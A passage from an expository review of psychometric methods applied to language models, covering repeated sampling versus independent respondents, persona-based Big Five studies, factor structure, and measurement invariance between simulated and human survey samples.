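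Earlier questions influence people too. Kang describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Gore led Clinton by 18 points when each was rated by the people who heard his name first, but the gap was only 3 points when each was rated by the people who heard his name second. But people also bring their own opinions to the interview, whereas every conversation with a fixed model starts from the same state.

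The first few answers might put the model into something like a mood or a character, which then produces the later answers. That would be a common cause within the conversation, and a factor model might describe it correctly. But it would only describe how one conversation differs from the next, and the researcher would have to rule out the possibility that the model is just copying its earlier answers. Shuffling the items helps, because copying makes an item's loading depend on its position. Reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait, also help, because a model that copies "agree" will agree both that it enjoys change and that it resists new ideas. Still, a model that merely keeps the content of its answers consistent would pass the reverse-keyed check.

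### Fourteen models that return probabilities

*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, October 2026) comes close to testing the independence argument directly. The audit covered 14 "decision models" from 11 providers, along with 47 ordinary generative models. Decision models are a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of generating text.

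The human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 items on work performance, attitudes to change and engagement. The researchers gave each model profiles of 100 of these employees, each with eleven facts such as age, education, position and employer size, and asked it to answer as that person would. Generative models wrote all 68 answers in one response, while decision models returned a separate distribution for each item. Most decision models received all the items in one request, but this seems to create little dependence between the answers. When the researchers split the request to one model, Tev1 4B, into three parts, 98% of its rounded answers stayed the same.

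A distribution is not yet an answer, so the researchers turned it into one in three ways:

- Rounded expected score: average the scale points, weighted by their probabilities, and round to the nearest point.
- Most probable category: take the scale point with the highest probability.
- Sampled category: draw one scale point at random according to the probabilities.

The model Jev 1.13 returned probabilities of 0.01, 0.15, 0.53, 0.30 and 0.01 for the points 1 to 5 when given the statement "I can plan my work so that I finish it on time" and a 22-year-old woman in a small service company. The expected score is 3.15, so the first two methods both give a 3. The third gives a 3 in about half of the draws and a 4 in about 30% of them.

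To compare a synthetic sample with the human one, the researchers computed all 2,278 correlations between items in each and correlated the two lists. A score of 1 means both samples have the same pattern of correlations. The table gives this score for six of the decision models and for a simple regression that predicts the answers from the profile alone. The second column gives the share of variance in a model's answers that depends on which respondent it is answering for.

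| | Share of variance from the respondent | Rounded | Most probable | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury Decide | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Clef Flash | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Clef | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Kev 4B | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Decider v1 27B | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Profile regression | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

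Sampling lowered the scores of all fourteen models compared with rounding, and more than halved the scores of seven. But it brought the answers to individual items much closer to the human distributions. An analyst who looked only at single items would therefore prefer sampling, the method that most damages the correlations.

Independent sampling explains the loss. Given the profile, the draws for different items are independent, so they add variance to each item but no covariance between items, which comes only from differences between profiles. If two items' expected scores are perfectly correlated across profiles, and a share $b$ of each item's variance comes from differences between profiles, their sampled answers correlate at only $b$. For Decider v1 27B that would be 0.02, too small to distinguish from the chance correlations of around 0.1 in a sample of 100. Mercury Decide has the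 largest such share and kept more of its pattern than the other models.

The researchers also sent 100 requests with no profile, which corresponds to repeated sampling from one fixed prompt. Most decision models are deterministic or nearly so, and the deterministic ones gave the same 68 answers to every request. Under the first two methods, their items had no variance. Under the third, sampling produced variance but no correlation between items, as the derivation predicts. A few models vary between identical requests. Jev 1.13 returned 99 different sets of rounded answers to the 100 requests, but this variation was only 2% of what the profiles had produced.

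Generative models kept some correlation between items even without a profile. An obvious explanation is that each answer can depend on earlier answers in the same response. The audit can't confirm this, because generative and decision models also differed in profile language, sampling and access route. Only GPT-6 Luna was available in both forms. It scored 0.57 on the correlation pattern as a generative model and 0.34 as a decision model under rounding, but nobody outside OpenAI can check that the two versions have the same weights.

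With profiles, the synthetic samples do have factors, and the researchers compared these with the human ones using Tucker's congruence coefficient:

$$\phi = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j \lambda'_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j^2 \, \sum_j {\lambda'_j}^2}}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ and $\lambda'_j$ are the loadings of item $j$ in the two samples. The coefficient is 1 if the loadings are proportional, and the usual threshold for fair similarity is 0.85. The median over the four questionnaires ranged from 0.39 to 0.79 across the decision models and was 0.82 for the typical generative model. It was 0.97 for the real answers of the same 100 people, who were also part of the human reference sample.

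Even high values call for some caution, because some similarity arises by chance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured how much in their earlier audit by shuffling the item labels. On the work engagement questionnaire, the average coefficient was 0.86 for the real labels and 0.76 for the shuffled ones, and 10 of 37 models did no better than chance.

The coefficient resembles an informal check of metric invariance between humans and a model, with profiles as the respondents. It ignores intercepts and cannot replace the full sequence of invariance tests. The researchers did not run a multi-group confirmatory analysis because it would be unstable with 100 rows and some items had no variance. Each version of Decider gave the same rounded answer for every profile on 13 items.

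To explain the overall pattern, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that people's answers to different items correlate largely because people differ in ways that the profile does not record. This seems right to me, as far as the data go.

A synthetic respondent can reproduce those correlations only by inventing such differences. Generative models appear to invent them and make them too large, since their items correlated 0.36 on average, compared with 0.22 in the human sample. The decision models' average correlations were mostly closer to the human one, but the profile moved nearly all their items up or down together, so the subscales were hard to tell apart.

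### Successive releases

The audit also compared versions of the same model, with the release as the group and the 100 profiles as the rows. The researchers scored each release from 0 to 1 on its similarity to the human sample, using five measures that covered item distributions, item correlations, reliability, one indirect effect and demographic differences. In 8 of 10 product lines, the newest release in this audit scored lower than the newest one in the earlier audit. In 5 of these, the drop was larger than resampling noise, and no line improved by more than noise. Claude Opus fell from 0.79 in version 4.7 to 0.74 in 4.8 and 0.61 in 5.5.

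Most of the drop for Claude Opus comes from the indirect effect, the noisiest of the five measures, which makes the drop less concerning. Without that measure, the difference between versions 4.8 and 5.5 shrinks from 0.13 to 0.02, although the newest release still scores lower in 9 of the 10 model lines. In three lines, the model's size class changed as well as its version. The new models tended to use a narrower range of the scale, but no difference between the old and new models as groups was significant after correction for multiple testing.

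This kind of similarity score can show that a new version answers differently. It can't show whether the loadings changed, the intercepts changed, or the model now gives the simulated employees different levels of the traits. A new version could also score the same even though its items work differently. Decider v1.1 27B is an easier case because 98% of its rounded answers matched those of its predecessor.

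### Thirty calls are not thirty respondents

Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, tested one of these decision models, JEV, in September 2026. They gave it 24 items on cultural values in English and Arabic. It answered each item as 12 Saudi personas, as 12 American personas matched to them on age and gender, and without a persona. They sent every prompt 30 times in each of eight request formats, which produced 288,000 answers.

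The repeated answers were almost identical. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between prompts rather than between repeated calls of the same prompt, was 0.997. JEV is therefore very repeatable, but this doesn't show that the items measure cultural values.

Asseri and Asseri therefore used the matched personas as the units of replication. They calculated confidence intervals for the national difference from 12 matched pairs, regardless of the number of calls. They add that they wrote the 12 profiles themselves and did not sample people, so the intervals describe only how much the result varies across those profiles.

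A formula for benchmark scores shows why extra calls stop helping. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, consider $n$ prompts with $k$ sampled answers each. If $\mu$ is the average probability of a correct answer and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that probability across prompts, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu - \mu^2 - \sigma^2}{nk} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

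More samples shrink only the first term. The same formula applies to 12 personas whose probability of agreeing with an item averages 0.7, with a variance of 0.09 across personas. One call per persona gives a standard error of 0.132, and 30 calls per persona reduce it to 0.089. No number of calls can bring it below 0.087. A researcher who treated the 360 answers as coming from 360 independent people would report 0.024, less than a third of the correct standard error. If repeated answers agreed with each other as closely as JEV's, the 360 answers would be equivalent to 360 / (1 + 29 × 0.997), or about 12, independent answers.

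*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this mistake pseudoreplication, and compares it to counting one participant who reads 40 sentences as 40 participants. This is compatible with the earlier result that separate calls are independent. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that repeated answers may be independent draws from one model's distribution without being independent in the way that different people's answers are. A thousand answers from the brainwashed Mr Brown are independent of one another once we know his probability of saying yes, but they give us information only about him.

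Repeated calls are still useful in a study with many personas, because averaging each persona's answers to each item removes much of the sampling noise. Each persona then gets one row in the data, so the repeated calls don't inflate the number of respondents.

### One distribution per item

Repeated samples from a fixed prompt estimate the model's distribution of answers to each item, which a researcher can compare across conditions without a factor model or a population of respondents. Suppose a model agrees with an item in 70% of 1,000 calls under one prompt and in 60% of 1,000 calls under another. The standard error of this 10-point difference is about 2.1 points, so the change in prompt almost certainly changed the answers.

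The comparison doesn't reveal what changed. In the measurement model, the expected score on item $j$ can rise by

$$\Delta\mu_j = \Delta\tau_j + \lambda_j\,\Delta\xi$$

even if the loading stays the same. Separating a shifted intercept from a change in the trait requires loadings, which repeated samples can't supply. JEV gave a practical example. Asked in English whether an organisation's rules should never be broken, its Saudi personas agreed more strongly than its American ones, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. In Arabic the difference was only 0.06. The Arabic wording might weaken the item, or the language might change the values that JEV attributes to the two nationalities. Asseri and Asseri had a single translation and could not separate its wording from the effect of Arabic as such.

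The distribution also need not resemble the spread of opinion among people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used data in which 31 generative models had answered 20 times for each of up to 30 employees. The repeated answers for each employee were far too concentrated. For every model, its pooled answers for all the employees predicted an individual's real answers better than its 20 answers for that individual did.

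Sometimes there is hardly any distribution to compare. Kang read the probabilities of yes and no from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and found almost all the probability on one answer for 17 of 18 pairs of questions. Swapping the labels for yes and no also changed several results. Kang recommends checking for both problems before interpreting such probabilities as survey answers.

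## Invented personas as respondents: two Big Five studies that disagree

Repeated calls with one fixed prompt produce no covariance between items because nothing relevant changes from one row of data to the next. If the prompt instead gives the model a different persona in each row, such as a shy person in one and a party-goer in the next, its answers to all the extraversion items should shift together, creating the covariance that factor analysis needs.

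In 2023, two groups of researchers gave language models personas and had them answer questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. Both took their personas from PersonaChat, a dataset of short self-descriptions. One group concluded that some models' scores were reliable and valid, while the other concluded that the scores could not measure personality in the models it tested.

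### 1,250 simulated respondents

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) began with Google's PaLM models and eventually covered 18 models, including versions of Llama 2 and GPT-4o. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

Each prompt consisted of a biography, an introductory phrase, one item and a request for a rating. One of the 50 biographies describes someone who likes mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. The researchers combined every biography with five introductory phrases, such as "Thinking about the statement", and five wordings of the rating request. Each of the 1,250 combinations (50 × 5 × 5) counted as a simulated respondent.

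Every simulated respondent answered 419 items, each in a separate call: 300 from the IPIP-NEO, a Big Five questionnaire, 44 from the Big Five Inventory, and 75 from tests of related traits such as aggression and creativity. The researchers always took the model's most probable answer, so all the variation in answers came from the prompts.

They first checked reliability with three coefficients, each of which had to reach 0.70. The best known is Cronbach's alpha:

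$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of items, $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of item $j$, and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the total score. If the items rise and fall together, their covariances make up most of the variance of the total, and alpha approaches 1.

They then checked whether the two Big Five questionnaires agreed. In the table below, "same trait" is the average correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for one trait, and "gap" is how far this exceeds the correlations with other traits. The researchers wanted a gap of at least 0.40.

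| Model | Alpha on the IPIP-NEO, lowest to highest trait | Same trait | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | −0.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.75 to 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Unlike PaLM 62B, the Flan-PaLM models had received extra training in following instructions. All the models without this training failed these checks, and larger instruction-trained models generally did better than smaller ones. The larger instruction-trained models also showed many of the correlations with related tests that researchers find in people. For example, simulated respondents with high agreeableness scores had low aggression scores.

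Serapio-García and colleagues considered a conventional factor analysis inappropriate, mainly because they averaged the items for each trait into one score and thought it enough for those scores to pass the other checks. They also doubted that repeating the same biographies with slightly different instructions creates the random individual variance that factor analysis needs.

This doubt seems justified. Each biography appears in 25 rows, and if those rows had an intraclass correlation of 0.8, the 1,250 rows would carry about as much information as 1,250 / (1 + 24 × 0.8) = 62 independent rows. The 50 biographies are also not all distinct. Two describe an East Asian pizza lover called Tom, and two describe a widow who wants to be a famous photographer.

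The researchers did run an exploratory factor analysis "with great caution". For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, over 72% of the IPIP-NEO items had a loading of at least 0.30 on the expected factor. For Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, the figure was below 45%.

### A hundred personas, or a forced first answer

Sühr and colleagues used the BFI-2, a newer, 60-item version of the Big Five Inventory that has 12 items per trait, divided among three narrower facets. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, all now several generations old.

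They first tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without personas, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. At every setting, the models gave the same answer to most items each time, which ruled out a factor analysis. The models presumably put nearly all the probability on one answer, so sampling at a moderate temperature rarely produced a different one.

The researchers therefore had to create the variance themselves. In two versions of the experiment, they used 100 personas and presented the items either in separate calls or in one conversation that included the earlier answers. In a third version, they used no persona but filled in the answer to the first item with one of the five options, and the model answered the other 59 in the same conversation. Each version produced 100 completed questionnaires.

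Forcing the first answer creates respondents whose only planned difference is that answer, so any factor might reflect how the model continues from it. The method also didn't reproduce the human structure. When the researchers fitted one factor to each trait, the average CFI was 0.39 for Llama 2, 0.74 for GPT-3.5 and 0.63 for GPT-4.

The next table gives the results with personas. The first figure in each cell is for separate calls and the second is for one conversation. The first three columns are averages over the five traits.

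| | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three facets per trait | CFI, all five traits | RMSEA, all five traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.85, 0.94 | 0.47, 0.49 | 0.46, 0.61 | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.20, 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70, 0.72 | 0.51, 0.74 | 0.39, 0.39 | 0.24, 0.36 | 0.13, 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90, 0.92 | 0.74, 0.78 | 0.50, 0.55 | 0.53, 0.58 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

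None of the models meets the usual thresholds of 0.95 for CFI and 0.06 for RMSEA. People don't either, although they come close with three facets per trait. With one factor per trait, GPT-4 in a single conversation fits about as well as the human sample. The human figures for all five traits come from a different, 50-item questionnaire. A sample of 100 rows is also small for a factor model with 60 items.

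The three-facet column seems to show the clearest difference, but for the language models, the researchers required the three facets of a trait to be uncorrelated. GPT-4's low CFI could mean only that its facets were correlated, as facets of one trait usually are. The human figure comes from the developers of the BFI-2, so the comparison is fair only if they imposed the same restriction.

The pattern of loadings is better evidence. In the human sample, the items for each trait load mainly on their own component, and reverse-keyed items have loadings of the opposite sign. None of the three models showed this clean grouping in any version of the experiment, and only GPT-4 showed some separation between ordinary and reverse-keyed items. The conclusion that these models lacked the human structure therefore seems sound, although the fit figures for GPT-4 make the evidence look stronger than it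 is.

Sühr and colleagues stopped there because no factor model of personality fitted the language models' answers acceptably, which left them without a baseline for the metric and scalar steps. Their finding that the BFI-2 is not invariant between people and language models is therefore a failure at the configural level, and they did not test whether the loadings or intercepts differ.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

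Sühr and colleagues also gave the three models a 50-item questionnaire without personas and compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. They reversed the scores of the reverse-keyed items, so that a high score always meant more of the trait, then subtracted the average of those items from the average of the other items. A respondent who strongly agreed with everything would get 5 − 1 = 4.

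People averaged about 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5 because they tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. Later work has looked for this response bias in 56 models.

If every persona has the same tendency to agree, the intercepts shift, so the answers would pass the metric step and should fail the scalar step. If the tendency is stronger for some personas than for others, it adds a separate factor. The developers of the BFI-2 included such a factor when they modeled people's answers and got an acceptable or nearly acceptable fit. When Sühr and colleagues tried the same model on the language models' answers, the software found no solution.

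An average score can hide all this. Sühr and colleagues (2026) point out that giving the same answer to every item produces a score near the middle of the scale, because the reverse-keyed items cancel the others. Human averages on the BFI-2 lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a five-point scale, so a model that ignores the content of the items can easily score within the human range.

### High reliability, poor fit

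GPT-4's alpha of 0.90 would normally count as excellent, but alpha depends on how much the items covary in total. A factor model also has to fit the pattern of which items covary with which.

Suppose a test has four items with equal variances, and every pair correlates at 0.5. One factor explains this perfectly, with a loading of about 0.71 for each item. In a second test, items 1 and 2 correlate at 0.9, as do items 3 and 4, but the other four pairs correlate at only 0.3. Both tests have an average correlation of 0.5 and an alpha of 0.80, but no single factor can reproduce the second pattern, which looks more like two weakly related traits.

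Sühr and colleagues therefore argue that neither alpha nor the related coefficient omega gives any information about reliability unless the factor model behind it fits. In an extreme case from the other study, PaLM 62B's conscientiousness items had an alpha of −0.55 and an omega of 1.00. Serapio-García and colleagues rightly rated this result unacceptable, since they required all their coefficients to be high.

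Poor fit with high reliability is still common. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) presents a questionnaire written for language models and reports alphas between 0.93 and 0.97 but a CFI of 0.53. The paper notes that broad personality questionnaires typically fit badly, and it relies on the same five factors having reappeared when the data were split in half. This is a reasonable defence of the factors, but it does not make the data suitable for the sequence of invariance tests.

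### Where the two studies really differ

Sühr and colleagues suggest two reasons why their reliability coefficients were lower than those for PaLM. The IPIP-NEO might suit language models better, or be more reliable simply because it is longer. Alternatively, the PaLM models might be better at simulating a range of human personalities.

Alpha depends heavily on the length of the questionnaire. If the items for a trait correlate at 0.2 on average, alpha is about 0.75 with the 12 items of the BFI-2 and 0.94 with the 60 items of the IPIP-NEO. If we assume the items are equally variable, we can also estimate their average correlation from alpha. An alpha of 0.97 over 60 items, which is typical of Flan-PaLM 540B, implies an average correlation of about 0.35, while GPT-4's alpha of 0.90 over 12 items implies about 0.43. GPT-4's items were therefore probably more closely related than those of Flan-PaLM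 540B, and its lower alpha is not evidence that it simulates personality less well.

The two groups also applied different criteria. A high correlation between two questionnaires shows that the personas keep roughly the same order on both. This could happen even if the model only sorted personas into pleasant and unpleasant people and gave the pleasant ones high scores on every desirable trait. The required gap of 0.40 partly guards against this, but it concerns total scores and doesn't show whether each item belongs with its trait.

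Judged by that gap, the studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Serapio-García and colleagues tested two of the models that Sühr and colleagues rejected, and both fell below the 0.40 threshold. Llama 2-Chat 70B reached 0.39, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, in a later release, reached 0.28. The most favourable results came from Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, which Sühr and colleagues did not test. A proper comparison would run both sets of checks on the same models, personas and questionnaire.

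### Later models

In 2026, Sühr and colleagues studied the problem again with the same release of GPT-4. They gave it the BFI-2 100 times at a temperature of 1 without a persona, keeping earlier answers in the conversation. This time 18 of the 60 items had no variance, and they analysed the rest. The item about being inventive had a loading of 0.25 on openness, compared with 0.60 in people, so openness explained about 6% of the item's variance instead of 36%. The 100 conversations differed only through random draws, so the 0.25 describes variation between them that may have nothing to do with openness.

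There is better evidence on newer models, and it is mixed. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested models such as Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash with personas built from survey respondents. The models often grouped most of the Big Five items as expected, but none of the comparisons with people reached metric invariance. The grouping seems to have improved since 2023, but the loadings still differ from those of people.

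Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, examined whether the variation comes from the personas at all. They gave 13 small open models five personas and crossed these with five equivalent versions each of the persona text, the instruction, the item and the option labels. For the same persona and item, the answer distributions under two equivalent prompts differed by an average of 0.5 to 1.05 scale points, depending on the model. For a substantial share of items, these supposedly irrelevant changes explained more variation than the choice of persona.

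The problem shrank in larger models but persisted at 14 billion parameters, the largest size they tested. Their prompt changes included replacing numbers with letters, a bigger change than the rewordings in the 1,250 combinations above. Still, a researcher who mixes personas and wordings in one table should check which of them produces the covariance.

### The experimenter chooses the variance

Suppose an actor fills in a personality questionnaire as 100 different characters. The answers would vary and would probably form factors. These factors would reflect our choice of characters and the actor's beliefs about people, such as whether kind people tend to be organised. Few people would take them for the structure of the actor's own personality.

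The choice of characters alone can change the number of factors. In the following example, a model plays people who are either outgoing or reserved and either kind or unkind. Each trait is scored +1 or −1. Two items measure extraversion and two measure agreeableness, and each item loads 0.8 on its own trait.

| Personas, in equal numbers | Covariance of the two extraversion items | Covariance of the two agreeableness items | Covariance across traits | Factors found |
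|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four combinations | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | Two |
| Outgoing and kind, reserved and unkind | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | One |
| Outgoing and kind, outgoing and unkind | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | One |

The model and the items work the same way in all three rows. In the second row, extraversion and agreeableness merge because the experimenter wrote no personas that were both introverted and kind. In the third, extraversion disappears because every persona is outgoing.

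The spread of a trait among the chosen personas also affects the loadings that researchers usually report, which they standardise by dividing by the spread of the answers. For an item with an unstandardised loading of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.36, the standardised loading is 0.80 if the trait has a variance of 1 among the personas, 0.55 if the variance is 0.25, and 0.94 if it is 4. A metric test relies on the unstandardised loadings keeping the same proportions, which they would if the linear model held for every persona. Researchers would have to check whether the AI's role-playing meets that condition.

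Averages depend on the list of personas too. If most of the biographies describe sociable people, the model will look extraverted. Even if a test passed the scalar step, comparing a model's average with a human average would partly mean comparing PersonaChat's biographies with a human sample.

Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, show how much the choice matters. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the Big Five Inventory and eight related scales, 13 subscales in total, with two sets of personas. One set was 150 PersonaChat biographies, and the other was 1,000 mostly demographic profiles from a British survey. The table shows how many subscales had an alpha of at least 0.70 and how well the Big Five model fitted. The incremental fit index (IFI) is similar to CFI.

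| Model and personas | Reliable subscales, of 13 | IFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, biographies | 11 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| GPT-3.5, demographics | 3 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, biographies | 13 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4, demographics | 4 | No solution | No solution |
| People | – | 0.75 | 0.06 |

The same release of GPT-4 went from 13 reliable subscales to 4 when the personas changed from biographies to demographic profiles. Petrov and colleagues suggest that biographies contain more clues about how someone thinks and behaves, and that age, sex and income are only weakly related to personality. The traits probably varied less across the demographic profiles than across the biographies.

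GPT-3.5 with demographic profiles also shows the opposite of high reliability with poor fit. Its RMSEA equals the human one, but most of its loadings are below 0.50. A factor model can fit well when items hardly correlate, because there is little correlation to reproduce.

Personas that describe traits directly avoid the shortage of variance, but they make the result more circular. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), researchers had models write personas from known personality scores. The personas' answers were mostly consistent, but the descriptions closely resembled the questionnaire items. If a prompt describes a talkative person and the item asks whether the person is talkative, a high correlation may show little more than that the model read the prompt. Researchers still use personas to create variance. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) states that its personas are meant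 to "maximise response variability".

### What range a model can produce

Defenders of personas can reply that they never meant to find the model's own personality. A chatbot plays many roles for its users, so it is useful to know which characters it can play and how consistently. For that purpose, control over the personas is an advantage, because it lets the experimenter choose which characters to test.

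Serapio-García and colleagues have good evidence for this use. They added trait adjectives to the prompts at nine levels, from "extremely" low to "extremely" high. For Flan-PaLM 540B, the median score on the targeted trait differed by an average of 3.67 points, out of a possible 4, between the lowest and highest levels. They also had the largest model in each of four families write social media posts under the same prompts, and used separate software to rate the personality expressed in the posts. Questionnaire scores and ratings correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

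The comparison with people favors the models because the researchers spread the personas evenly from one extreme to the other, whereas most people are somewhere in between, and a wider spread raises correlations. The adjectives in the prompt also influenced both the questionnaire answers and the posts. Still, the experiment shows that the prompt changes more than questionnaire answers. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) extends the question to task performance, comparing models under personality prompts with the same models without them.

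The range may still be narrower outside the questionnaire than inside it. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), demographic personas shifted models' questionnaire answers in the directions expected of the groups described. The probabilities the models assigned when generating text also shifted, but in no coherent direction and without following the human patterns. Even a correctly measured range doesn't show where the model falls within it when no persona is assigned. An evaluator needs to know that to judge whether a new release is more honest than the last.

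## Personas copied from real people: simulated samples that pass some invariance tests

The personas in the 2023 studies came from a collection of invented biographies, so the researchers who chose the collection also chose how much the traits varied. Later researchers instead took the recorded facts about each person in a real survey and had a model answer as someone with those facts, producing a simulated sample with the same make-up as the real one. Some of these samples fit factor models well enough for the whole sequence of invariance tests.

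### Simulated men and women

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues, 2025) tested four questionnaires for invariance across gender, using answers that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave as simulated residents of the United Kingdom. The prompt gave a gender, an age and usually an ethnicity, followed by all the items at once. The model answered under three wordings of the prompt, and the researchers averaged the three answers to each item. Each study simulated 300 to 331 people.

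The second study comes closest to copying real people. Its 153 simulated men and 178 simulated women matched the age and gender of 331 people who had answered 25 items on how competent they felt with digital technology. The table gives the CFI at each step for all four questionnaires.

| Questionnaire | Configural | Metric | Scalar | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of climate change | 0.827 | about 0.82 | 0.640 | 0.554 |
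| Digital competence | 0.954 | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| Shame and guilt about using AI | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Anxiety about AI | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.965 |

Cipriani and colleagues allowed CFI to drop by at most 0.010, a common limit, and RMSEA to rise by at most 0.015. On digital competence, constraining the loadings to be equal barely changed CFI, but constraining the intercepts lowered it by 0.021, about twice the limit. Chi-square also rose much more at the intercept step, by 273 compared with 37 for the loadings, although each step added 19 constraints. The chi-square values imply that RMSEA rose by about 0.014 at the intercept step, which is within the limit.

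Cipriani and colleagues described this as "limited evidence for scalar invariance" but still counted their hypothesis as supported, and they reported full invariance across gender in their abstract. Yet when they compared the simulated sample with the real one, they called metric invariance only partially supported because CFI had dropped by 0.016. By that stricter standard, scalar invariance across gender failed. The small drop at the strict step doesn't change this, because the strict model includes the equal intercepts that had already failed.

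On the climate questionnaire, the expected factors fitted poorly even before any constraints, and the scalar step failed badly. The two questionnaires about AI passed every step. (CFI can rise slightly as constraints are added because it adjusts for model complexity.) But the researchers had chosen the items for these two by running factor analyses on the simulated answers, so the items already suited the data.

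### A test of how the model portrays people

GPT-4o-mini produced the answers in both groups with the same weights, and the prompts for the two groups differed by one word. If scalar invariance had held on digital competence, a gap between the two averages would have shown how much more competent GPT-4o-mini makes one gender appear than the other. This could be useful in an audit for stereotypes, but it would not measure GPT-4o-mini's own competence or any other trait of the model.

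The failure at the scalar step also concerns how the model portrays men and women. It might mean, for example, that GPT-4o-mini's simulated men rate themselves higher at fixing technical problems than their greater general confidence would explain. Cipriani and colleagues tested gender only in the simulated data, so they could not check whether real men and women differ in this way.

The loadings should also be interpreted narrowly. In the digital-competence study, the prompts for the simulated men differed only in age. The items could therefore covary among the men only because answers changed with age, or because the model's earlier answers in a response influenced its later ones. Metric invariance means that these patterns were much the same for both genders.

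The correlations with the real sample support this reading. Simulated scores for general digital competence correlated 0.27 with the real people's scores for general digital competence, but 0.35 with their problem-solving scores. All six simulated subscales correlated most strongly with real problem-solving, which would make sense if the simulated people shared only age and gender with their originals.

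A simulated sample can also pass because gender barely affects the model's answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested this in their first audit by changing one fact in otherwise identical employee profiles. Changing the gender moved the answers by only 0.06 human standard deviations, while switching between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved them by 0.49. If the word that defines the groups has no effect on a model's answers, both groups are samples from the same distribution, and every step of the sequence should pass.

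All of the rows in Cipriani and colleagues' data come from one model with fixed parameters. They acknowledge in their discussion that treating the model's sampling noise as differences between individuals may be a category error, a point they credit to a personal communication from B. May.

### Fourteen thousand copied respondents

Personas that include more than age and gender might behave more like real people. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested this using data from 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They described each participant by 31 recorded attributes: country, nine facts about circumstances such as education and health, and answers to 21 questions about personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each participant, with each question in a separate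 call.

The researchers used a regression to predict the answers from the 31 attributes, for the real people and for each model. The first three rows of the table are in units of the human variance on the same question, averaged over the 15 questions.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remaining variance | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
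| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Effective dimensions, out of 15 | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

People who share a profile still disagree about most things, because the profile omits much about them, such as their personal history and mood. The models' answers contain little of this variation. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination, meaning that the persona determines the simulated answer far more strongly than the real person's. The simulated answers correlated 0.59 (Gemini) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the typical human answer for the profile, but only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answer of the person the model was copying. A regression fitted to other people's answers reached 0.44.

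Some of the unexplained variation in human answers is measurement error, which a simulation doesn't need to reproduce. But Suchecki and Florès calculate that error would have to make up more than three quarters of the variance in a typical human answer to account for the gap with GPT-5-mini. A more serious limitation is that the 21 values always came directly before the question, which may have increased their influence.

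Repeating the questions restores little of the missing variation. GPT-5-mini answered every question three times for 1,000 of the personas, and the variance between repeated answers was 0.098. That is 12% of the variance in people's answers that the profile doesn't explain (0.808).

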